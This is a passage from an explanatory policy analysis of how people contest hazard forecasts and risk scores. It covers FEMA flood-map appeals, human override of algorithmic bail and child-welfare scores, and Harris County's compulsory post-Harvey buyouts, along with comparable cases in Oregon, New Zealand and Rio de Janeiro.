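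Edward Bintz, who owns a beachfront house in South Bethany, Delaware, followed the procedure and has been in dispute with FEMA for more than a decade. The facts come from *Bintz v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. The 2005 map put the flood height on his street at 12 feet. FEMA proposed 10 feet in 2013, then 13 in 2015.

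The change from 10 to 13 came from an assumption about how the dunes would erode. Under FEMA's standard rule, if a dune's cross-section above the still water level is less than 540 square feet, the model assumes that the storm washes it away and leaves a gentle ramp. If the cross-section is larger, the dune retreats and keeps a steep face. In South Bethany, FEMA's contractor did neither. It removed the dunes entirely but assumed that the road behind them would survive, which left a steep slope at the road's edge. It justified this with old photographs, news stories and local officials' accounts. FEMA's guidelines allow such departures only when the historical evidence is definitive.

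The judge set aside the 13-foot figure because FEMA had not sufficiently explained why it departed from the standard method. The judge sent the matter back to FEMA without deciding what the right height was.

FEMA withdrew the 2015 map and restored the 2005 map for the town. The older map was worse for some of Bintz's neighbors, and their premiums rose sharply. Bintz and other owners suggested restoring the withdrawn map everywhere except at his property, but FEMA said this was not feasible. To redo the study, FEMA hired Compass, a firm that had reviewed the 13-foot map in 2015 and approved its method. Compass again used a nonstandard erosion method and this time arrived at 12 feet. That figure may be correct, but a court that sends a forecast back should probably also require a different firm to redo it, because most contractors are reluctant to say that their earlier advice was wrong.

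Bintz sued again in 2022. One dispute was over how rare two past storms had been. FEMA rated Hurricane Sandy and Winter Storm Jonas as having at least a 10 percent chance of occurring each year at South Bethany, while Bintz said they were 30-year and 70-year storms. This mattered because heavy erosion in a common storm implies much worse erosion in a rare one. FEMA relied on a regional study of 186 simulated storms, and Bintz relied on records from the nearest tide gauge, at Lewes, and on publications by the Army Corps of Engineers. In a report recommending judgment for FEMA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained that a court is "not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency". It asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation connecting them to its decision. The court found that FEMA had done so, and it did not need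 to decide how rare the storms were.

Judges mostly review the reasons for a forecast, so an agency that loses can win the second time by explaining much the same method better. This does little to protect an owner who has a better estimate. It could do more to protect owners from a secret AI score, because a county that can't find out how its supplier's model works will struggle to explain the score. Courts can also answer legal questions that engineers can't, such as whether FEMA may demand more proof than Congress did.

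### When a person checks the score

Agencies that use scores about people tend to offer a cheaper safeguard by letting an employee who sees the score override it. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination.

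*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed bail cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, that were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Judges deciding without it generally did better than they would have by following its recommendations mechanically, partly because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily often for nonwhite defendants.

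Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In the court they studied, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The two results are compatible if the tools differ in quality and judges differ in skill. Together they mean that an agency has to measure how well its own reviewers perform instead of assuming they are good.

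In child protection, reviewers look more useful. In Grimon and Mills's (2025) randomized trial, *Better Together?*, some teams screening reports of neglect saw an algorithm's score and others did not. Children whose cases went to teams with the score were less likely to go to hospital with injuries later, although those teams did not simply follow the score. In Allegheny County, a technical fault temporarily gave call screeners wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the county's score alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent.

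Overrides can also add bias. Kentucky law set a default of release without cash bail for defendants with low and moderate risk scores. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who received risk scores at sentencing gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores implied. This may well have been deliberate, since many judges consider young people less to blame, even though they are more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts that relied most on the scores.

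Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Unlike many reviewers, the Allegheny screeners had information of their own. They had heard or read the caller's account and could look up the family's history. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing. Reviewers also need time. An employee who must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

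An agency can test its reviewers in two ways. It can put cases with known mistakes into their queue, such as a file that contains another family's report, and count how many they catch. A reviewer who catches only 3 of 20 is not an effective safeguard. The agency can also follow up on people whom reviewers released despite a flag. The flag discussed earlier is right 11 percent of the time, so if reviewers picked at random, police would arrest about 110 of every 1,000 released defendants for violence. If police arrest 60, the reviewers are using information that the tool lacks. The agency cannot run the same check on decisions to detain people with low scores, because it cannot observe what they would have done if released.

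### Rights to a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. A company may make such a decision when it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Where national law authorizes the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who confirms every score does not count. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to catch mistakes at any particular rate.

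The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum practices for those uses, including testing before deployment, operator training and human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover a county that buys a child-welfare score or a state judge who reads one. It would probably apply if FEMA used a neural network to draw flood zones.

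In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify procedures for contesting decisions by two choices lawmakers make. Lawmakers can write the steps and deadlines into law or only require that some procedure exist, and they can set a standard the result must meet or leave the outcome to whoever hears the complaint. For flood maps, Congress set both a 90-day appeal period and a standard, that a map must not be scientifically or technically incorrect. Article 22 sets neither steps nor a standard, so the company designs the procedure its customers use to challenge it. M-25-21 leaves nearly as much open.

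The lack of a standard is the more serious gap for coercive decisions. A parent who gets a prompt meeting with a sympathetic official gains little if the official can confirm the score without saying what would have changed it. A detailed procedure can also fail, as Palm Beach County found, if it requires evidence that the challenger cannot produce.

### Which forecast applies in the meantime

While a panel considers a flood map, the last map FEMA finalized stays in force. FEMA tells appellants that insurance remains available under that map until FEMA resolves the conflict and the new map takes effect. Under the U.S. Code, if the owner challenges FEMA's final decision in court, the new map applies during the case unless the judge suspends it for good cause. Bintz's second appeal delayed FEMA's revision from February 14, 2022, until April 5, the day after FEMA rejected the appeal. The 12-foot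 figure then applied while the lawsuit continued.

Keeping the old map during an appeal protects owners from a requirement that may be mistaken, but if the new map is right, it leaves people without a warning or a duty to insure. A house at the edge of the true 1-percent floodplain has just under a 10 percent chance of flooding during a ten-year dispute. The old map can also be the stricter one, as it was for Bintz's neighbors.

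The rule is reversed for defendants, who usually stay in jail during the appeal if a judge detains them because of a score. Whoever benefits from the rule that applies during an appeal has a reason to prolong it. Homeowners therefore gain when a flood appeal is slow, and prosecutors lose nothing from delay in a bail appeal.

It would be better to base the interim rule on whether an action can be undone. A county should never demolish a house or evict its owners while an appeal is open, and detention should continue only if a judge has ruled on the person's case within days. Warnings can go out at once. Required insurance falls in between. If the owner buys a policy and then wins the appeal, a refund would cover most of the loss, but someone else would have to pay for the months the owner was insured.

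### New York on two maps

New York City and FEMA reached a compromise of this kind in October 2016, when FEMA agreed to redraw the maps. Until the new maps were ready, insurance would follow the old ones and the building code would follow FEMA's stricter 2015 draft. In their joint announcement, they estimated that using the old maps for insurance would save coastal households a total of tens of millions of dollars a year.

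The split makes sense because a new building will stand for decades and is expensive to raise later, whereas an owner can buy insurance in any year once the map changes. If the flood levels in FEMA's draft prove too high, the builder has paid for some extra elevation and gained some safety. The city could hold builders to the draft while telling homeowners that it overstated their risk, because the building rule is meant to prevent building too low and the insurance rule is meant to prevent overcharging.

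Keeping the old flood map in force during the appeal left out some houses that both sides thought were in danger. The city itself placed 230,000 residents in the high-risk zone, but no lender had to require flood insurance for those who lived outside the old map's zone. FEMA could not have put the agreed part of the new map into effect on its own, because federal law keeps the whole old map in force during an appeal. Congress could change the law so that the area both sides accept takes effect immediately and the appeal covers only the rest.

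An interim rule matters more the longer it lasts. The agreement was ten years old by October 2026. The NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice's *NYC Appeal of FEMA's Preliminary FIRM Maps*, an undated page, describes FEMA as still updating the maps with new data. The wider mapping program has been in poor condition to finish large studies. ASFPM's *What the FEMA Review Council Report Gets Right — and Wrong*, from 2026, refers to FEMA's "near shutdown" the year before. The two sides had also promised a second set of maps showing the effects of sea-level rise, for planning and construction. New York's announcement gave no end date for the interim arrangement, and a city that accepts one should set a date after which some agreed figure takes over.

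### Oregon withdraws its map

Oregon had an appeals process for its wildfire hazard map, but the legislature abolished the map anyway. A 2021 law required the state to map wildfire risk property by property. The state released the first version in June 2022 and withdrew it about five weeks later after many complaints. The second version, released in January 2025, put about 106,000 properties, or 6 percent of the total, in the category that triggers rules on fire-resistant building and clearing vegetation. Owners received individual letters and had about two months to appeal, so in this respect Oregon did better than FEMA does.

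The appeals did not settle much, because much of the anger was about things no appeal could change. The map used weather, climate, terrain and vegetation to estimate how fire behaves in the landscape, not how well a house would resist it, so an owner who had cleared the brush and put on a metal roof got no credit for it. Others blamed the map for canceled insurance policies and higher premiums. A 2023 law already barred insurers from using it for either purpose, but many owners did not believe this made any difference, and an appeals officer could do nothing about the price of a policy.

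Governor Tina Kotek paused decisions on the appeals in February 2025 while the legislature considered what to do. The state Senate passed the repeal unanimously, the House passed it by a wide margin, and Kotek signed it in July. The building and vegetation rules are now models that local governments may adopt. The repeal did not change the fire hazard, and it gave owners the same result whether or not their objections were sound.

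Oregon might have kept the map if owners had been able to benefit from protecting their houses. An owner who raises the land can get a letter from FEMA taking the property out of the flood zone, even if the neighborhood stays in it. Oregon could have kept the hazard rating for the landscape and let an inspector certify that a house already met the requirements. It could also have started with the warning letters and added the rules a few years later, once people had seen the appeals process correct some mistakes.

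## Running a compulsory buyout that can be challenged

After Hurricane Harvey, Harris County, Texas, used its flood maps to make owners in seven neighborhoods sell their homes. The program covered 585 households, most of them renters, and 390 owners of businesses or property. *Mandatory Home Buyouts in Houston, Texas* (New America, 2024) describes it as the only compulsory buyout on that scale in the United States. Residents had several ways to dispute the price, but almost no way to dispute the judgment that nobody should live there.

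### From an offer to an order

Harvey flooded more than 160,000 homes in the county in August 2017. The county's flood control district had been buying flood-prone buildings from willing owners since 1985, with FEMA money that it could not use to force anyone out. In Allen Field, a neighborhood on Greens Bayou where some families have lived for generations, only a handful of owners sold between 2001 and 2017, according to the environmental news site Grist. Few owners accepted new voluntary offers after Harvey either.

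In 2020 the Commissioners Court, the county's governing body, made the buyouts compulsory. It planned to acquire more than 400 properties with $224 million from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD approved the plan, although it calls voluntary participation "critical to success" in its own guidance on such grants. The closest American precedent was Minot, North Dakota, which acquired 229 properties after a 2011 flood.

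### How the county chose the neighborhoods

In August 2020, Harris County officials told residents at an online meeting that each property in the buyout areas had to meet at least two of three tests: being in the 10-year floodplain, being in the floodway, and being under more than 2 feet of water in the 1-percent flood. The county's slides for the meeting, *Public Town Hall Post-Disaster Relocation and Buyout Program* (2020), list these tests.

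New America reports a different rule, under which a property qualified if its area had at least a 10 percent chance of flooding each year, or had a 1 percent chance and was next to a bayou. A house outside the floodway with a 10 percent annual chance of shallow flooding passes that rule but fails the one on the slides. The county has a guide to how it chose the areas, but each owner also needed to know how their own property had scored.

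Officials also relied on flood history. Over 40 years, the buyout areas had flooded an average of more than 12 times each. An area with exactly a 10 percent chance of flooding each year should flood about four times in 40 years, and would almost never flood 12 times by chance. Either the buyout areas have a much higher chance of flooding each year, or the county counted storms that reached only some of the streets and yards.

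A count for a neighborhood can't show what happened inside one house. Perla Garcia said at a 2022 workshop that her raised house in Allen Field took in no water during Harvey, though the storm left mud underneath and damaged the roof (National Academies, *Buyouts and Other Forms of Strategic Relocation in Greater Houston, Texas*). Dolores Mendoza's house nearby stood 6 feet off the ground and still took in several inches of water.

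New America puts the neighborhoods' chances of flooding over the next 30 years at between 20 and 97 percent. The top figure is about 11 percent a year and passes the illustrative 75 percent threshold for compulsory purchase. The bottom figure is about 0.74 percent a year, which is too low for the high-risk flood zone and fails both versions of the county's rule. It may come from a different model or from averaging in some drier lots. Residents of that neighborhood had good reason to ask why it was included, but the program offered no hearing where they could do so.

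### What an owner could dispute

About 50 families in Allen Field received letters about the buyout around March 2020, as the pandemic began. A case manager then collected each owner's documents, and an appraiser valued the property. Owners who had bought before Harvey got offers based on their property's value before the storm. Harris County Housing and Community Development, the department in charge, encouraged owners to accompany the appraiser and point out improvements.

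An owner who disliked the offer had 30 days to make a counteroffer. If the two sides still disagreed, the county sued to take the property by eminent domain. In Texas, three court-appointed property owners then hear evidence and set a price, and either side can ask for a trial. Owners can also argue that the government doesn't need the land, but Texas courts accept the government's view unless it acted fraudulently, in bad faith or arbitrarily. If the county estimated that a house had a 90 percent chance of flooding over 30 years, an engineer's report putting the chance at 60 percent probably wouldn't be enough to show any of these.

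| Stage | What the owner could dispute | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the neighborhood | Nothing formal until 2024; after that, the decision to acquire the property and how much of it | The county, by phone or email |
| Appraisal | Improvements that the appraiser had missed | The appraiser |
| Offer | The price, by counteroffer within 30 days | The county |
| Eminent domain suit | The price; the taking itself only on narrow grounds | Court-appointed property owners, then a trial court |
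| Relocation help | Whether the household qualified, and for how much | The county |

By August 2024 the county had bought 184 properties by agreement and 228 by eminent domain, and had 13 left to buy. Some of the owners whose cases went to court were probably willing to leave, because officials had earlier advised people unhappy with the price to seek a better one there.

That advice may have been sound. The average price was $325,430 in eminent domain cases and $73,800 in agreed sales, though the cases took about four months longer. But the eminent domain cases included several mobile home parks, valued at an average of $3.9 million. If they included all five parks in the buyout areas, the parks would explain about a third of the gap, and commercial buildings might explain more. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, because the two averages imply an overall average of about $213,000,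 while New America gives $155,687. The county could settle whether the advice was sound by publishing the first offer and the final price for every house.

### The county's case

Officials had serious reasons for not leaving the choice to residents. Allen Field has two streets and one way in and out, and the water there was chest-deep during Harvey. Floodwater can still trap a family in a raised house, and someone then has to rescue them. Christy Lambright, who directed the county's disaster recovery planning, told Grist that no detention pond or wider bayou would save these neighborhoods, and that the county needed their land to protect others.

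Voluntary buyouts would also have left a few scattered houses, each needing a road, on land the county wanted for floodwater. Some residents wanted to leave. Lena Apodaca, a widow who had lived in Allen Field for four decades, told Grist that she didn't want to face another flood alone.

Residents most needed to test the engineering claim that "nothing would work," which can mean that no design would keep the water out or that no design was worth its cost. Grist cites a 2018 report from Rice University's Baker Institute, which found that governments had largely avoided flood projects along Greens Bayou because low property values made the cost hard to justify under federal standards. Low prices therefore made the homes both hard to justify protecting and cheap to buy.

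Mendoza's house cost the county about $60,000. Houses in Fall Creek, a wealthier and whiter neighborhood on the same bayou, cost more than ten times as much and have about the same flood potential, according to Grist, but the county did not force anyone there to sell. A flood control official denied that the district had unfairly targeted poor neighborhoods and said that HUD requires certain grants to benefit areas with low and moderate incomes. That requirement explains why the money went to poorer neighborhoods, but not why residents there had to sell.

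The county could have published a comparison between buying out the houses and raising them, which owners could then have challenged. Even rough figures show why owners would have wanted one. A resident of Richwood, another town that Harvey flooded, told the workshop that raising a house there costs $100,000 to $150,000. At the higher price, raising the 300 or so single-family houses in the buyout areas would cost $45 million. By mid-2024 the county had spent more than $190 million of HUD money on the buyouts. Comparing these totals is unfair to the county, because raising houses doesn't keep the road dry or make room for floodwater, and the $190 million also bought other land and helped renters move. Only the county could have worked out a fair comparison.

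The neighborhood approach also included buildings that were not substantially damaged. Harris County Housing and Community Development's *Involuntary Buyout & Relocation Program* lists 114 properties due for demolition. Of the 106 whose condition the department had established, 34 were not substantially damaged. For its voluntary program, the Harris County Flood Control District considers whether the community supports a buyout and allows for alternatives if it doesn't, according to its *Volunteer for a Home Buyout*. The three tests for the compulsory areas did not include community support.

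### Paying for the next home

A flood-prone house sells for little, so the sale price won't buy a safe one. Federal relocation law adds a second payment equal to the difference between what the government paid and what a comparable home costs. The county's slides used the invented example of Mrs. Rodriguez, who had no mortgage and whose house was worth $50,000. A comparable home cost $150,000, so she received another $100,000 and still owed nothing.

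The offer depends on which homes count as comparable. The housing department told owners that it matched bedrooms, bathrooms and lot size. But New America found that the program used family size, so three people in a five-bedroom house would get an offer based on a three-bedroom one. Comparable homes cost $191,051 on average, while the typical home in the areas where most people moved was worth $316,000. Mendoza's new house was bigger and outside the floodplain, but her property taxes and homeowner association fees were seven times as high.

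Federal law bars people without legal status from relocation payments, so perhaps 80 of the 585 households were left with only the purchase price of their cheap homes. In 2020 the county set aside $1.5 million of its own money for them, which was too little to make up the difference. In June 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously to add $7.7 million, according to Community Impact's *Harris County slates $7.7M to help mobile home communities required to relocate* (2023). This let these households receive up to $210,000, the same limit as everyone else.

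Delay cost people money too. The county told owners in August 2020 that it would make every offer by December 15. In June 2022 Marcial Sanchez, who lived in Allen Field, told the workshop that residents were still waiting. A county aide said there that home values had risen by about 30 percent. A family that needed $190,000 for a comparable home at the start would then have needed about $247,000.

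The county had also warned owners against making repairs, because the sale price would not reflect them. When a freeze burst pipes across Texas in February 2021, some families went without a kitchen or a spare bathroom for more than a year. Owners had 30 days to answer an offer, but the county faced no consequences for making one eighteen months late. A better rule would require the agency to recalculate the payment on the day a family buys its new home and to pay for essential repairs until then.

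### One complaint and twenty interviews

In May 2022 an owner complained to HUD that the program discriminated against him because of his race and national origin. The county denied this, and HUD made no finding. A year later the county agreed to take only part of his land and gave him the right to lease back some of what it took. So the county could reduce a taking when an owner pressed it, although in its slides it had offered an appeal only on the price.

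The complaint led to the *Voluntary Compliance Agreement/Conciliation Agreement*, which HUD and the county announced on August 26, 2024. The county had to train its staff, get HUD's approval before starting another compulsory buyout with HUD's disaster money in the next two years, and send the remaining owners a notice of their rights in English and Spanish. One right listed in the notice is to appeal the decision to acquire the owner's property, "including the scope of the acquisition".

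This was the first formal route for contesting the flood judgment itself, but it is weak. The owner appeals to a county representative, and the agreement sets no standard or deadline for an answer and provides no outside reviewer. The route also came late, since by that month the county had acquired 97 percent of the properties.

In *HUD Conciliation Agreement An Important Step towards Protecting Homeowners' Rights*, Meg Duffy, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, describes families who did not know they could appeal even the price. The group has been interviewing buyout participants with a consulting firm and researchers from Texas A&M University. The first results, published in December 2025, cover 20 people. Fifteen reported harm to their own or their family's physical or mental health, and 11 described financial hardship, according to Texas Appleseed's *Study Reveals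 Communication Failures in Harris County Buyout Program* (2025). Officials had told people to expect the process to take about six months, but for some it took more than two years. The median final package among the 16 people who gave a figure was $247,500. Only about a quarter of the homes for sale in the county in 2023 cost less than $250,000.

The researchers interviewed 20 people, about 3 percent of the households. Even in a random sample, 15 of 20 reporting harm to their health would be consistent with a true rate among participants of about 53 to 89 percent. People who agree to long interviews probably differ from those who don't, and the study had no comparison group of neighbors who stayed in a flood zone through a pandemic and a freeze. Texas Appleseed also opposes compulsory buyouts. The interviews are much better evidence of how the process failed. If someone describes receiving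 a notice in a language she couldn't read, or resubmitting the same papers to each new caseworker, her account is evidence that it happened, even if it doesn't show how common the problem was.

Duffy, Sloan and colleagues' *Harris County Home Buyout Study* also lists changes that helped: the local fund, a better relocation formula for people in mobile home parks, temporary offices in the parks, and an advisory committee that included residents. The county made all of these changes after the program started, some of them after residents complained at public meetings.

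The program ended in 2026. The Texas General Land Office, the state agency that passed on HUD's money, recorded in its *April 1, 2026 thru June 30, 2026 Performance Report* (2026) that the compulsory buyout had completed its close-out under one of the federal grants. The Harris County Judge's Office's *Harris County Invests $931 Million in Federal Harvey Recovery Funds* (2026) gives a total of 733 "households, properties, and businesses" relocated from the floodplain, without separating compulsory from voluntary moves. In July 2024, almost 90 families were still looking for a permanent home. A final account should show where they ended up and what they owe.

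### Arguing about the hazard in New Zealand and Rio

In New Zealand, a forecast ended some people's right to live in their own homes. In May 2005, heavy rain sent a debris flow, a fast slurry of boulders, logs and mud, through part of the small coastal town of Matatā. It destroyed 27 homes but killed nobody. Whakatāne District Council planned a structure to catch the next one but abandoned it. The council then had engineers estimate the danger to life and offered to buy the homes most at risk. District rules can't normally stop an existing lawful use of land, but regional rules can, so the regional council banned people from living in those homes after March 31, 2021.

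The residents' association challenged the new rules in the Environment Court, a specialist court that hears expert evidence and can judge the hazard for itself. The association settled with the councils, and the court approved the rules in December 2020. The residents still had to leave, but they had been able to contest the debris-flow forecast before a court that could reject it. Owners in Harris County could turn to nobody with that power. The councils also had a stronger reason to act on a small probability, because a debris flow can kill people in their homes with almost no warning.

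After Cyclone Gabrielle in February 2023, New Zealand sorted damaged properties into three categories. Owners in Category 1 could repair and stay. In Category 2, works such as a stopbank (a levee) or a raised floor could make the risk tolerable. In Category 3, the danger to life was too high and nobody could reduce it at a reasonable cost, so councils offered to buy the homes. Owners could refuse. Category 2 matters most for contestability because it requires an official to state whether works would fix the problem, which is an engineering claim that an owner can check.

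Owners could ask for a review, and Auckland set up a process for disputing a category. Some owners argued that their home was more dangerous than the council thought, because a Category 3 rating came with a buyout offer. In almost all challenges to FEMA's maps, challengers argue that the risk is lower than the map shows. An agency that offers owners something of value when it forecasts a high risk will hear about more of the risks it has missed.

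Residents can also produce their own forecast. After landslides killed dozens of people in Rio de Janeiro in April 2010, the city moved to clear several hillside settlements that its geotechnical agency had classed as high-risk. Residents at the top of the Santa Marta favela had an independent engineer inspect the slope, and he argued in his report that drainage and retaining works could let most of them stay.

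The engineer's clients wanted to keep their homes, and the city, which was preparing for a World Cup and an Olympics, may have had other uses for the land. Neither report should be accepted just because of who wrote it. But because both cover the same slope, a reviewer can compare them house by house and estimate the cost of the works that the second one proposes.

Few poor neighborhoods can pay for a rival flood study. In Harris County, 1 percent of the $190 million would have given each of the seven areas about $270,000 to hire an engineer of its choice, roughly what Livingston, Montana, spent on its own study.

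### When a voluntary offer isn't voluntary

A government can also empty a neighborhood without using eminent domain. De Vries and Fraser (2012) studied four American buyout programs that were officially voluntary and found that only 65 percent of the homeowners thought they were voluntary. Barbara McEntyre, who led a recovery committee in neighboring Liberty County, told the National Academies' workshop that emergency services would not help people who refused a buyout there. This is one person's account and doesn't establish that anyone was denied help, but a family with small children might well sell because of the rumor alone.

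Less dramatic pressure works the same way. An agency stops clearing the ditches, or holds back repair money because it hopes to demolish the street. The first families leave, and people dump trash on the empty lots, as Mendoza said they did on hers. The remaining houses lose value, which makes the next offer look better. No single official has forced the last few households out, but they have no real choice, and they have nothing to appeal because nobody has made a decision about them.

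In both Matatā and Harris County, a voluntary offer came first and a compulsory rule followed. Anyone who now gets a voluntary offer has reason to wonder whether a compulsory rule will come next if they refuse.

An agency can remove much of the doubt about whether a buyout is voluntary by stating in the offer letter what will happen to people who refuse. It might promise that for 15 years it will maintain the road, drainage and emergency cover, and won't use eminent domain unless a new forecast passes the threshold for compulsory purchase and survives an appeal. An agency that won't make these promises is running a compulsory buyout and should give residents the protections that come with one.

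### If an AI forecast picks the homes

Suppose the county's next program uses a company's AI model to score every address, as in the Medina family's case, and buys the homes with the highest scores.

| Protection | In Harris County | If an AI model selects the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the value before the flood | Yes | Needed unchanged; use the value before the county published the scores, too |
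| Payment for a comparable home | Yes, but delay and rising prices eroded it | Needed unchanged, and recalculated on the day of purchase |
| Equal help whatever a person's legal status | From 2023, with local money | Needed from the first day |
| Notice in the owner's language, with the reasons for selecting that house | Notices often in English only; reasons given by area | The score, its range, the inputs and the cut-off for that address |
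| A hearing on the forecast before an outside body | No | Essential, and before the county votes to buy |
| A costed comparison with raising or protecting the homes | No | Needed; a flood score can't show whether works would be cheaper |
| Money for the residents' own expert | No | Needed more, because the owners don't live near one another |
| Deadlines that bind the agency | No | Needed, because a score goes out of date |

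If the county chose houses one by one, it would spare the five families at the dry edge of the street, who would lose their homes under a neighborhood average. But it would also lose its best arguments, because it couldn't build a basin on two hundred lots scattered over forty neighborhoods, and it would still have to maintain the road past each empty lot. It would have to justify every purchase by the danger to the people in that house, and in many cases raising the floor would be enough to protect them.

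Scattered owners are also less able to fight a buyout. Harris County changed its program partly because neighbors went to the Commissioners Court together, with help from a community group, the Texas Organizing Project. Two hundred strangers with high scores won't meet on their own, so the county should offer to put them in touch and let them appeal as a group.

Most of the payments in the table have no equivalent when the forecast is about a person. American courts don't generally compensate defendants whom they jail before trial and then acquit, so a defendant who unsuccessfully contests a forecast gets nothing even if it was wrong. The hearing on the forecast therefore matters even more to defendants than to owners.

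Harris County required the comparable home for a displaced family to be outside the flood zone, but houses outside the zone flood too. With an AI model that scores the flood risk of every address, the county could also tell families the score of any house they are thinking of buying before they sign.

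## Finding out who appeals and who bears the loss

One Harris County owner kept part of his land because he complained to HUD. Some of his neighbors may have had equally good grounds but never complained. An appeals process corrects mistakes only for the people who use it, so evaluating one requires finding out who appeals, who wins and who bears the loss.

### Whose flood maps change

Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, compared FEMA's preliminary flood maps with the current versions. They laid building outlines over both versions and counted how many buildings had entered or left the high-risk flood zone in each county and census tract (a neighborhood of roughly 4,000 people). A net total of more than 20,000 buildings had left the zone. Changes were more common in places with more expensive homes, newer buildings and a larger share of white residents.

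We would expect that pattern if money and know-how help people win appeals. But the maps can't show who asked for a change, and FEMA also corrects its own drafts. The age of the buildings suggests another explanation. Builders regrade land and bring in fill, so terrain data collected before a subdivision was built will be wrong there, and its owners will have more real mistakes to correct.

Weill (2023), in *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information*, studied a longer period and found a different racial pattern. Weill compared the flood zones of about 2005 with those of 2019 and checked both against First Street's flood model. Map updates removed about 2.4 million homes from the zone and added 1.1 million. By First Street's estimates, 1.7 million of the removals were correct, but the other 700,000 or so homes were still in danger, and another 5.2 million homes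 that should have been added were not.

Both removals and omissions were more common in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. Weill compared homes in the same county that faced the same type of flooding. In the quarter of neighborhoods with the largest Black share, homes were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave the zone than in the quarter with the smallest. Homes there that belonged in the zone were also about 16 points more likely to be missing from it. Income did not explain the difference, which Weill attributes to older inaccuracies in the maps and to flooding from heavy rain, which FEMA's maps mostly leave out.

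The two findings are compatible because they cover different stages. Weill measured all the changes to the maps over about fifteen years, including those engineers made without anyone objecting. Lea and Pralle measured changes starting from FEMA's draft maps, when residents could object. Weill doubts that local lobbying drove most of the removals, since about 70 percent of them look correct. First Street's model is also only an estimate, and part of the 5.2 million reflects FEMA's decision not to map flooding from rain, a decision no owner could have appealed.

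A better forecast can keep its gains even when appeals are unequal. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor values homes with an algorithm, and owners can appeal to the assessor and then to a Board of Review. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reports that both the number of appeals and the size of the reductions rise steeply with a home's value. Appeals to the assessor changed the values of about 10 percent of the homes in the sample, and the share reached about 15 percent after the Board of Review. The final values still kept the algorithm's improvement over the older system, which had put a heavier burden on cheap homes.

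### What an objection costs

An owner who disputes one ground height needs a surveyor. Suppose the survey costs $600. In Weill's data, insurance inside the zone cost about $1,000 a year on average, so an owner who wins and drops the policy saves about $10,000 over ten years. The survey pays for itself if the chance of winning is above 6 percent, though the true saving is smaller because the owner also gives up the cover. On those figures, a survey is worthwhile in most doubtful cases. Owners who don't get one have probably never heard of the procedure or don't have $600 to spare.

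A town that disputes the river model needs an engineering study. Livingston, Montana, spent about $270,000 on one, or $34 for each of its 8,000 residents. The same study would cost a village of 500 people $540 each, including those on high ground who would gain nothing. New York City could spread the cost of its consultants over millions of residents.

An individual coastal owner who appeals may face costs meant for a city. Lee County, Florida, says appeals against its new maps must concern the technical side of FEMA's storm-surge model. The county collects and forwards owners' appeals without reviewing them. According to a FEMA graphic (2022), a submission does not qualify as an appeal if its data need further processing before they can go into the map. An owner with a dated photograph and a sound point about the surge model therefore has to find a coastal modeler.

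### Who sells and where they go

Buyouts are unequal in a different way, since poor counties may get no help at all, while in richer counties the poorer neighborhoods may lose more homes. *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 43,633 purchases that FEMA funded between 1989 and 2017. Counties where local governments ran buyouts had higher incomes and denser populations than other counties, probably because applying for a grant takes staff. Among counties with similar flood damage, population and income, the whiter ones were more likely to take part. Within counties that ran buyouts, the homes that governments bought were in ZIP codes with lower incomes, less education and more racial diversity than the rest.

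These records cover only buyouts that owners could in principle refuse. New America notes that since 2015 the Army Corps of Engineers has required the buyouts it funds to be compulsory, so the national pattern may not hold for people who had no choice.

In *Managed Retreat*, Elliott and Wang traced 9,551 owners who sold their homes through FEMA's main buyout program. Half moved no more than 7.4 miles by road. Their average flood score fell from 5.6 to 2.1 on First Street's 1-to-10 scale, although 8 percent moved to a home with a higher score. Of the people who left majority-white tracts and stayed within 20 miles, 96 percent settled in another majority-white tract. The matching figure for people from majority-Black tracts was 48 percent.

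Owners in majority-white tracts also sold at higher flood scores than owners elsewhere. Elliott and Wang interpret this as a sign that those owners tolerate more risk. Officials could also have produced the pattern by making offers in Black neighborhoods at lower levels of flood risk. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using national data, which list completed purchases but not refused offers.

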